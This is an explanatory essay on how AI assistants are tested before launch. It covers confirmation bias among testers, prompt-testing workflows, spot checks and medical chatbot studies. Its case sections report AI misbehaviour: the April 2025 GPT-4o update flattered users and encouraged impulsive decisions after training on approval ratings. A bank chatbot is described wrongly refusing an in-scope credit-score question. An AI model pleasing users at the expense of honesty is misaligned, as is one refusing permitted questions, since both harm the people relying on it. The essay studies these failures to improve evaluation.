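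These figures come from a sample too small for statistically significant conclusions, and one student's tests earned more than half of the test-driven group's score. Some of the 348 errors may also be disagreements rather than mistakes. If the requirements don't state what should happen, two students can reasonably make different choices, and one student's test will then fail the other's program. The council would have the same difficulty with questions its documents don't cover, because somebody would first have to decide what a good reply is.

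### Deadlines and instructions

Researchers disagree about which tests count as challenging. Suppose a specification requires a telephone field to reject letters. Leventhal and colleagues would call typing letters into the field a negative test, because the input is invalid. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, would call it consistent with the specification, because it only checks a stated requirement. For them, an inconsistent test checks something the specification doesn't mention, such as whether the field accepts the plus sign in an international number.

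If a specification describes invalid input, testers who follow it line by line will write negative tests without having become more critical. This may partly explain the improvement that Leventhal and colleagues saw with complete specifications. The improvement is still useful, since the tests get written. If the council wrote down what the assistant should do when its documents contain no answer, when a question is ambiguous or when a resident has a false belief, staff who test only what is written would test those cases too.

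Salman and colleagues studied whether time pressure makes testers more biased. In the original experiment, at the University of Oulu, students designed tests for a music application from its specification. One group had 30 minutes and regular reminders of the time, and the other had an hour. The researchers compiled a reference list of 18 consistent and 50 inconsistent tests, and measured what share of each type a student covered. All 42 students in the analysis covered a larger share of the consistent tests than of the inconsistent ones. Time pressure did not significantly affect this bias, although the group with less time reported feeling more pressure. After three replications, however, the combined results of the four experiments showed significantly more bias under time pressure. The results also varied between sites, and the researchers could not identify why.

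A launch date probably affects the choice of questions in another way. Klayman and Ha describe a university admissions panel that could check its judgement by admitting some students it expects to fail, but this would lower the quality of its intake. An acceptance test also has two purposes, to find out about the assistant and to get it released. A question the assistant is likely to fail helps with the first but hinders the second, and the people who choose the questions often want the launch.

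Telling testers to be more critical may not be enough. The lecturers in Oulu had encouraged their students in every lecture to think up tests that went beyond the specification. In *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017) reviewed 65 articles, 23 of which dealt with confirmation bias, and found little research on how to reduce such biases. They cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's view that warnings and simple feedback rarely work and long training is expensive, so it may be better to change the task than the person. Salman and colleagues suggest changing the task by automating the consistent tests and having people spend their time on the inconsistent ones.

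### A workflow that supplies harder cases

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, changed the task for people who write prompts, the standing instructions that tell a language model how to behave in an application. Prompt writers usually edit the instructions, try a few examples and edit again. Lee and Kahng built a system that takes over the work of thinking up examples:

1. A language model reads the current prompt and writes user messages that the prompt probably handles badly.
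2. The user marks each response as correct or incorrect and gives a reason for any failure, either in their own words or by picking one that the system suggests.
3. The system writes three similar messages, to check whether the reason applies beyond the first example.
4. The system proposes a change to the prompt, which the user can accept, edit or reject.
5. The new prompt runs on every example collected so far, so the user can see what it has fixed or broken.

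Lee and Kahng illustrate this with a bank's chatbot that must answer only questions about finance. The system might suggest a test case in which a customer wants to manage their credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses because it classifies the question as one about employment. The user marks the refusal as incorrect, and the prompt gains a rule that questions about credit scores are always in scope. A builder who wrote tests from a list of the bank's products would probably not have mentioned a job application.

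In an experiment, 16 university students in South Korea wrote prompts for moderating comments on a campus forum and on a restaurant review site. Each student used the full system for one site and a plain version for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. The plain version had the same editor and test table, but users had to invent their own examples. With the full system, 93 of 179 test examples (51.9%) exposed a failure at some point in the session, compared with 23 of 86 (26.7%) with the plain version.

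The workflow clearly produced more failing examples in the same time, but the percentages exaggerate how much better it was at finding different failures. Whenever a student looked into a failure, the system wrote three more messages designed to reproduce it. Like the rewordings in the previous section, these count for less than new questions. The gain in variety was smaller. Lee and Kahng sorted the examples by 24 features, such as the target of a comment and its tone, and the average student's examples covered 13.8 of them with the full system and 11.7 without it. Some students complained that the suggestions were too similar.

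The better evidence is that the prompts improved. After each task, students labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers checked whether the model agreed when it followed the student's prompt. The F1 score, which combines the share of problematic comments that the model caught with the share of flagged comments that were actually problematic, was 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the plain one, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.024). But the students had only two sets of 20 comments, and the full system also helped them write the prompt, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from harder examples. The study supports the claim that suggested cases help inexperienced people find failures quickly, but it doesn't show how much they would help a council with a question-answering assistant, because judging a comment is simpler than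 answering a resident's question.

### Questions written with the answer in view

Suppose the council's staff take this advice and test a less obvious topic, what happens to a parking permit when its holder moves house. One of them finds the relevant passage in the council's documents:

*Permit holders who relocate within their zone must transfer the permit to the new address. The original expiry date still applies.*

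The staff member writes, "Can I transfer my permit if I relocate within my zone?" In the opening example, a resident in this situation asked, "permit runs out friday but ive moved, same zone, do i start again". The assistant has to find the passage before it can answer either question.

A simple search looks for passages that share words with the question. It ignores very common words and gives the others a score of ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word, so that rare words count for more. Suppose there are 1,000 passages, of which 5 contain "relocate", 10 "transfer", 20 "zone", 40 "permit", 50 "Friday" and 100 "start". The scores are then 5.3, 4.6, 3.9, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.3. The documents also include a passage about parking hours: *Zone permit hours are Monday to Friday. Restrictions start at 8am.*

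| Question | Score for the passage on moving | Score for the passage on hours |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member's | 17.0 | 7.1 |
| Resident's | 7.1 | 12.4 |

The assistant easily finds the right passage for the staff member's question, because the question repeats "transfer", "permit", "relocate" and "zone". The resident's question shares only "permit" and "zone" with that passage. It shares "permit", "zone", "Friday" and "start" with the passage on hours, so the assistant may reply that parking restrictions begin at 8am.

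Many assistants now search by meaning, using lists of numbers that place "runs out" near "expires" and "moved" near "relocate". This would probably help the resident, but wording affects more than the search. The staff member knew which facts the passage depends on and put exactly those in the question. The resident doesn't say what kind of permit it is and combines a move with a renewal, so a good reply needs two passages and perhaps a clarifying question. The staff member also started from a passage that contains an answer, so was unlikely to ask about something the documents don't cover. The legal charity in the first section avoided this by including questions that its websites did not answer.

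Researchers who build question-answering datasets have met this problem before. For *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues paid people to read Wikipedia paragraphs and write questions about them. The instructions encouraged writers to use their own words, and the website disabled copying from the paragraph, but the writers could still see the text. For *TyDi QA* (2020), Clark, Choi and colleagues showed people only the first 100 characters of an article and asked them to write questions that they wanted answered and that the extract didn't answer. The researchers then looked for a suitable article, which often didn't contain the answer. As they expected, these questions shared fewer words with the text around the answer than questions in datasets built the way *SQuAD* was.

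The source of the questions can change which system looks better. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compared two question-answering systems, one that searched for passages by matching words and one whose search had learned from examples which passages answer which questions. On SQuAD, whose question writers had the answer in front of them, the word-matching system got 33.2% of answers exactly right and the learned one got 20.2%. On WebQuestions, which consists of questions people had typed into Google, the word-matching system got 17.7% and the learned one got 36.4%. A team that tested only on SQuAD would have chosen the worse system for real users.

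These datasets differ in more than wording. Lee, Chang and Toutanova point out that SQuAD's questions come from only 536 articles, which makes it a poor dataset for training a learned search. Some of the reversal therefore probably isn't due to vocabulary. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would need the same questions in both wordings, like the council's pair.

### Questions that a model writes from documents

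It is now easy to have a language model write questions about each passage in a collection, and the council could have thousands by the end of the day. But the model works with the answer in view, just as the staff member did. In *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021) found that the question-writing models of the time favoured questions that shared many words with the passage. Adding the generated questions to a system's training data often made the system better at questions of this kind and worse at those that shared few words with the passage.

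Today's models are far more capable, and they will write in the style of a hurried resident if asked. This helps with vocabulary, but a model that works through the documents still takes its topics from them. Models may also share the human habit of choosing cases that should work. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (Salman, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4, like the students in Oulu, designs more tests that follow a specification than tests that go beyond it. The paper proposes dividing the work among several AI agents to counter this bias.

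When a model writes test cases, its instructions greatly affect how many of them expose failures. Before their experiment with students, Lee and Kahng ran a simulation that used fixed rules in place of four moderators with different policies, so that no person or model had to judge the results. When they asked a model for typical user comments, only 3.1% exposed a failure, compared with 49.7% when they asked for comments that would make the moderation system fail. The first step of their own workflow reached 63.5%.

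Another result from the simulation makes it less likely that the 3.1% simply reflects how easy typical comments are to moderate. Before any improvement to its prompt, the system agreed with the simulated moderators on only about 40% of 20 comments that the researchers had collected from real websites. The researchers had deliberately made eight of the 20 ambiguous, so the sample was harder than ordinary traffic. But even if the system got all eight wrong, it must also have failed on about four of the 12 clear-cut ones. A builder who relied on the model's version of a typical comment would have expected almost no failures.

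## What does trying an assistant out by hand catch and miss?

Before approving the launch, the council's head of digital services would probably also try a spot check, which means chatting with the assistant informally and judging its replies by eye. The tester doesn't need a list of questions and can follow up on anything that looks odd. If the assistant explains that a permit moves with its holder, the tester can ask "so nothing more to pay then?" and may get a reply that contradicts the first one. A list written beforehand is unlikely to include that question, because it only makes sense after the assistant's first reply.

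A spot check relies on the tester's own knowledge to judge whether a reply is correct. Someone from the parking office will notice if the assistant quotes the wrong fee. A manager who doesn't know the fee can judge only whether the reply is clear and plausible, and language models often write wrong replies that are both.

### When testers stop

Informal testing leaves few records, so it is hard to find out how many conversations people try or what makes them stop. Some evidence comes from *Testing the Untestable* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 99 reports by software engineering students. The students worked in 21 teams, and each team built an application around a language model, such as a meal planner or a film recommender.

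The most common method was exploratory testing by hand, in which a team sets some goals, such as trying unusual inputs, and adapts as it goes. The second most common was ad hoc testing, which has no plan and usually leaves no notes. Fewer teams wrote test cases in advance. Some wrote automated tests, mainly for the ordinary code around the model. Most teams combined several methods. They may have preferred informal methods because they had no stored answers to compare replies with. Ignorance of the alternatives is a less likely reason, since the course had taught the students scripted and automated testing and graded them on it. Some students found it hard to tell whether a reply was wrong or merely unexpected, and teams relied on their own judgement. Professional teams may do better, but they face the same difficulty.

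One student reported that the team altered its query "many times until we received consistent and correct results". Stopping at that point can mislead the team. Suppose an assistant gets 30% of questions wrong, and the team tries five questions after each edit to its instructions. The assistant has a 17% chance (0.7^5) of getting all five right. If the edits make no difference and the results vary independently between rounds, the team still has an 84% chance of seeing five correct answers in at least one of ten rounds, and will probably credit the last edit. Trying five new questions after the final edit would be a fairer test, as long as the team didn't go back to editing whenever the results were bad.

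*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found similar habits among people with no background in AI. Participants were given a prototype tool for designing a chatbot by writing instructions to a language model. The tool included a way to test instructions systematically, but they didn't use it. Instead, they tried things as they occurred to them and generalised from a few cases. One good reply can make a poor instruction look reliable, and one bad reply can make a tester abandon a good instruction. The study dates from the time of GPT-3, and current models follow instructions much better, so its findings about which instructions work are mostly of historical interest, but its findings about how people test depend less on the model.

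Later tools present test cases without the user having to ask for them. Lee and Kahng's workflow in the previous section does this. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes another such system, built for online communities that design a bot together. The system generates scenarios to provoke discussion about how the bot should behave.

An organisation can also add a few rules to its hand testing. Oommen (2025), in *Evaluating UCM Internal Chatbot ChatUCM*, describes an acceptance test for a medical centre's staff chatbot. At least two people try each question, so that their ratings can be compared, and the pass mark is 75%. Oommen presents the mark as a compromise, given a "very low sample size" and the wish to get the chatbot into service. The rules make the test repeatable, unlike a casual chat, but a weak assistant can still pass when the sample is small. For example, an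 assistant that gives good replies only 60% of the time has about a 32% chance of passing a test of eight questions.

### Looking for faults and trusting more

A short trial can also leave testers more confident than its results justify. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants used the researchers' tool to talk freely with the chatbot and flag anything they thought was wrong. They held 551 conversations, just over two each, and mainly looked for problems related to their own everyday use.

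Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after the search than before, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag a problem.

Finding no problems in so few conversations is not surprising. If ten members of the council's staff had two conversations each, a fault that appears in 5% of conversations would have a 64% chance of turning up at least once, and a fault that appears in 1% would have an 18% chance. If the staff recognised the fault only half the time, the chances of their noticing it at least once would fall to 40% and 10%.

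Participants also often looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, according to *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland account of the research. Developers look for these too, so a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb has passed a test its makers probably prepared it for. Participants could overlook subtler faults, such as social bias in an otherwise helpful reply. Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may have the right instincts about what could go wrong but lack the means to expose it.

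They offer two explanations for the rise in trust. The first is that people treat a chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned, although it is probabilistic. Someone who sees the chatbot decline to insult a minority may conclude that it has a principle against doing so, but the same request could get a different reply on another attempt. The second is that people judge trustworthiness by surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performs and how useful it seems. The university's account also lists a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations. A tester sees these cues in nearly every reply, including most of the wrong ones.

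Some increase in trust could be reasonable. A person who expected to find serious bias within minutes and found only one clumsy sentence has learned something favourable about the chatbot. How much they have learned depends on how likely the search was to reveal bias if it was there. Suppose a user would flag something in 20% of searches of a faulty chatbot and, by mistake, in 5% of searches of a sound one. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability that the chatbot is sound from 50% to 54%. Such a search justifies only a small increase in trust. We can't tell which participants increased their trust too much without knowing how often the chatbot failed on the kinds of question they cared about.

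The search for faults may also not have caused the increase, since ordinary use may have the same effect. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people used a chatbot for various tasks without being asked to look for faults. Their average trust in AI generally was 3.57 beforehand, and their average trust in the chatbot was 3.85 afterwards. The two scores measure slightly different things, so this is only weak evidence. A direct test would randomly assign some people to search for faults and others to use the same chatbot normally, then compare the changes in trust.

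The link between initial trust and flagging also has several possible explanations. Trusting people may search less thoroughly, or they may judge the same replies more leniently than sceptics do. Sceptics may also flag good replies. Any of these would give a council reason to include some testers who expect the assistant to fail, and to have someone else check what they flag. People who built the assistant or want it launched are likely to start with more trust in it than most.

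### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's testers were much better prepared than the participants in that study. They are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, and they spend a lot of time with each new model before release. In April 2025 some of them had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The other tests looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

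OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed such updates:

| Stage | What it measured | What it showed about this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on prepared datasets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Spot checks by experts, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers found the behaviour slightly off |
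| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Sycophancy was not covered |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage | Users seemed to like the new model |

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

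The way OpenAI trained the model helps explain why the A/B test missed the fault. Developers improve a model by having it write replies, scoring them with several reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, so training on them probably made the model more agreeable.

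The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings. Both a more flattering model and a better one would be expected to do well on them, so the good result could hardly distinguish between the two. A larger test would have measured users' preferences more precisely without solving this problem. Ratings given during a conversation also miss what happens later. Someone may be pleased when the chatbot supports their decision to leave a job, then regret the decision a month later. The company admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

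The offline evaluations missed the fault because none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company had also tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Testing them together could have exposed the problem only if one of the evaluations had measured sycophancy.

The hands-on testing picked something up, but only vaguely. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had measured well. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

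OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks, add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and list known limitations when announcing even small updates. In 2026 it published a method for replaying recorded conversations with a new model before release, which could test the model on kinds of personal conversation its testers might not think of.

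### How much was the testers' unease worth?

The episode can be read as evidence that expert judgement deserves more weight. The testers noticed a change that had not shown up in any measurement, and a rule letting them block the launch would have spared users several days of bad advice. OpenAI draws roughly this lesson when it says the testers "were picking up on a blind spot" in its other tests.

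This may be partly hindsight. The value of the testers' unease depends on how often they feel the same about updates that turn out well, and OpenAI gives no figure for that. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers are uneasy about 80% of the harmful updates and 40% of the harmless ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has an 18% chance of being harmful, up from 10% for updates overall. If they are uneasy about only 10% of the harmless ones, the chance is 47%. A company could find out how well its testers' doubts predict harm by recording them before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

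The other reading is that OpenAI lacked a specific test. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Someone could have written 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and counted how often the old and new models approved. A change large enough for OpenAI to recognise within three days of release would probably have shown up in that count, and the result would have been harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling.

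For sycophancy, the second reading seems stronger because the company knew about the problem and could have measured it. That reading helps less with a fault nobody has named yet, since evaluations measure only what someone has decided to measure, while a person in conversation can be bothered by something unexpected. The testers' unease was weak evidence for abandoning the update but a good reason to investigate it. OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have spent a few days asking the testers which replies bothered them, looking for a pattern and testing both models for it.

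OpenAI also found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Even experienced testers can judge only the conversations they think of having. If few of them asked for advice the way someone in distress would, they would have seen little of the behaviour that mattered most.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

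People outside the city government did the most revealing hand testing of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which resembled the council's invented assistant. The city launched it in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using Microsoft's AI service and information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, the city's commissioner for small business services told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust". A partner in the company that worked on it told the same panel that the commissioner's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?"

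Later that month, reporters from two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published the chatbot's replies to questions that a small business owner might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances. A lawyer who represents tenants then asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if the landlord failed to make repairs, and got a firm no. When the reporters asked the same question twice, they got two replies very different from the one the lawyer got. After the city added a warning not to use the replies as professional advice, the reporters asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional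 business advice, and it said yes.

This was also a spot check, and it worked because the reporters could check the replies against the law, asked about matters where a wrong reply could do harm, and had no launch to protect. One wrong reply about tips showed that the fault existed, but not how often the chatbot failed. Mayor Eric Adams did not dispute the errors and promised to fix them. According to TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*, he also argued that technology has to go into real use. Real use exposes faults that testers miss, but employers who followed the advice about tips would have broken the law in the meantime.

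Little is known about how the city tested the chatbot before launch. At a hearing recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), an official from the Office of Technology and Innovation could give no details of the testing. The office later gave the city's auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the summary has too little detail to establish whether anyone tested for inaccurate or inconsistent replies, or how often testing took place.

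A thin record doesn't prove that nobody asked the right questions, because testers may have found faults and the city may have launched anyway. A Route Fifty (2026) writer asked Atlanta's city chatbot about police accountability and received forms for reporting a change of address to the municipal court. The writer concluded that no one had tested the chatbot with questions residents actually ask. This is plausible, but the reply alone doesn't prove it either.

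The city told the auditors that its chatbot was 95–99% accurate. The auditors objected that the city had divided by the number of questions "recorded" instead of the number asked. Measured against the number asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The city also left out replies it had classed as having "room for improvement".

The auditors and the city disagreed about users' ratings in the same way. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people left a rating, 50 of them a thumbs-down. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the city put it at about 2.25% of all replies, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200. Neither number is a failure rate, because the city's figure counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, and the auditors' figure covers a small group that may include an unusual number of annoyed users. To estimate the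 failure rate, someone would have had to check the replies to a random sample of the questions against the city's rules.

The auditors also tried the chatbot themselves. When they asked about disposing of business waste, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", yet answered in detail when they moved "kid" to the end. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors warned that this sensitivity to wording might particularly affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language. They recommended red-teaming, a structured search for faults. The city disagreed with the recommendation and said it already did this.

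In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving as the city faced a $12 billion budget gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested the cut. City officials had told the auditors they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, the trial stage before full release. By 4 February the city had taken it offline, leaving a notice that its "beta test has ended".

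## What changes when people ask in their own words?

The resident whose parking permit runs out on Friday writes without capital letters, doesn't say what kind of permit it is, and asks about a move and a renewal at once. If the assistant replies badly, any of these features could be the reason. Even a good reply may not help, because the resident still has to understand it and act on it. The council's test ends once the reply is marked, so it can't detect whether a resident misunderstands the reply or fails to act on it.

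The best evidence on how much these differences matter comes from medicine, where doctors can agree on right answers and many people ask chatbots about their symptoms.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical situations. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose what they would do from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice.

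Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each description suggested. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

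The researchers also ran what amounts to a known-answer test. They gave each model the full text of each scenario with the same two questions and collected 60 replies per scenario.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Chose the best action when tested alone | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
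| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the participants using the models, which works out to a rate of about 48% or slightly less. The models alone chose the best course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

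A buyer relying on the known-answer test might also have chosen the wrong model. When the models were tested alone, Llama 3 was best at naming conditions and Command R+ was worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in real conversations. The margins of error overlap, so the reversal may be chance, but a buyer could not have told from the test alone that Llama 3's lead might disappear.

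### Where the correct answers went

The last column of the table divides the drop from 94.9% to 34.5% into two parts. On average, 68.6% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost because no relevant condition came up, and at least 34 more because participants left out of their final answer a relevant condition that had come up.

Incomplete descriptions explain much of the loss during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, but in the other nine they never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was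 or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended a partial US telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

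Two participants in the study told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call the messages very similar, but only the second mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The missing detail partly explains the different advice. The advice to rest was still poor, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

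The loss after the conversation has little to do with how people asked. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked the right suggestions only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

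The scoring exaggerates this loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so a participant who copied every suggestion would have scored higher than one who chose carefully between them. But someone deciding whether to call an ambulance has to choose, and the control group did better under the same scoring.

By a rough calculation, asking better questions would have helped participants less than making better use of the answers. At most about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition (0.345/0.686) ended with the participant naming one. If participants had described their symptoms well enough for the models to perform as they did when tested alone, but had still used correct suggestions at that rate, about 48% (0.949 × 0.50) would have named a relevant condition, which is no better than the control group. If they had asked the same questions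 but adopted every correct suggestion, the figure would have been about 69%.

### Wording with the facts held fixed

People's messages differ from prepared questions in both content and wording. To measure the effect of wording alone, a researcher has to write the same facts in a patient's words.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, did this with 60 cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot. Those cases are in the first person, but few patients would write so precisely. The cases give exact durations and counts of inhaler doses, and half include measurements such as laboratory results. The original prompt also required the model to choose one of four levels of urgency by letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

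A language model rewrote each case in words a patient might use, with instructions not to add or remove any fact. A doctor compared every rewrite with its source and found that eight of the 60 had changed the urgency or the content. One made a relative the narrator, and four softened signs of urgency. The researchers replaced all eight. Without the check, they would have counted some changes of fact as effects of wording.

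They ran the cases through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model replied in prose, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each assigned the reply a letter. The table gives the share of replies that fell within the range the original test accepted.

| | Model chooses a letter | Model replies in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
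| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The patient's wording raised the average score by 2.6 points when models had to choose a letter and lowered it by 1.9 points when they replied in prose. Both differences are much smaller than the drop that Bean and colleagues found. Results varied somewhat between models. In prose, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.2 points lower with the patient's wording than with the original prompt, while three of the six models stayed within a point.

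Results varied more for the few emergencies in the set, though apparently more with the form of the reply than with the wording of the message. Four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, had "go to the emergency department now" as their only accepted answer. With the original prompt, 16.7% of replies fell short of this. With the patient's wording, 50.0% fell short when the reply was in prose, but only 20.8% did when the message asked for a letter as the answer.

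All the prose replies that fell short got the label "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". But on the diabetes case without laboratory results, the models had advised checking blood sugar now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the reading was high. A four-letter scale has no option for such a plan. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that each format produced new replies, so some of the difference may come from the advice itself rather than from how it was marked.

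In a smaller study of 17 scenarios, the same researchers found the opposite. Patient-style messages scored 6.4 points higher than exam-style ones. But the researchers also changed the standing instructions and the form of the reply, and some messages left out measurements. The study of 60 cases is better evidence about the effect of wording because it changed fewer things at a time.

These rewrites don't isolate the effects of spelling mistakes, missing punctuation or an anxious tone. A team can test for those by adding them to a message and seeing whether the advice changes. It also has to rerun the unaltered message, because advice can change between identical runs. If the assistant gives different advice on 6% of reruns and on 10% of runs with spelling mistakes, the mistakes account for about four percentage points. The MyCity chatbot's replies could also change when the auditors repeated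 a question, so some of its apparent sensitivity to small changes of wording may be variation between runs.

The direction of errors matters as well as their frequency. In the study of 60 cases, prose replies to the patient-style messages tended to overstate urgency when the message included measurements and leaned slightly towards understating it when the message gave only symptoms. Averaging the two kinds of message would have hidden this difference. A resident who leaves out details could similarly get a different kind of error from one who includes everything.

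### Exam questions and simulated patients

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on substitutes. Bean and colleagues checked whether two common substitutes would have predicted their results.

One was a set of 236 exam questions that mentioned the conditions in the study's scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. In 56 of 60 comparisons, a model scored higher on the matching questions than the people who used it did on the scenarios. In several cases the model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while its users scored below 20%. A model's exam score on a topic also didn't correlate with its users' score on that topic. This is weaker evidence than the difference in level, because some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, so one lucky guess could move the score by 17 percentage points.

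The other substitute was the simulated user, a language model that plays a person talking to the assistant. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model.

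The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the best course of action in 57.3%. Their score on conditions fell below the models' own score by a little over half as much as the human score did. Their score on the course of action did not fall, since the models alone had scored 56.3%.

The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did, whereas human participants with the same scenario and model disagreed with one another. The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another for the course of action, people scored only two to three points higher. For conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise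 because there were only ten scenarios per model, but the simulations would have given a team little help in deciding where its assistant needed work.

### Does the gap persist with newer models?

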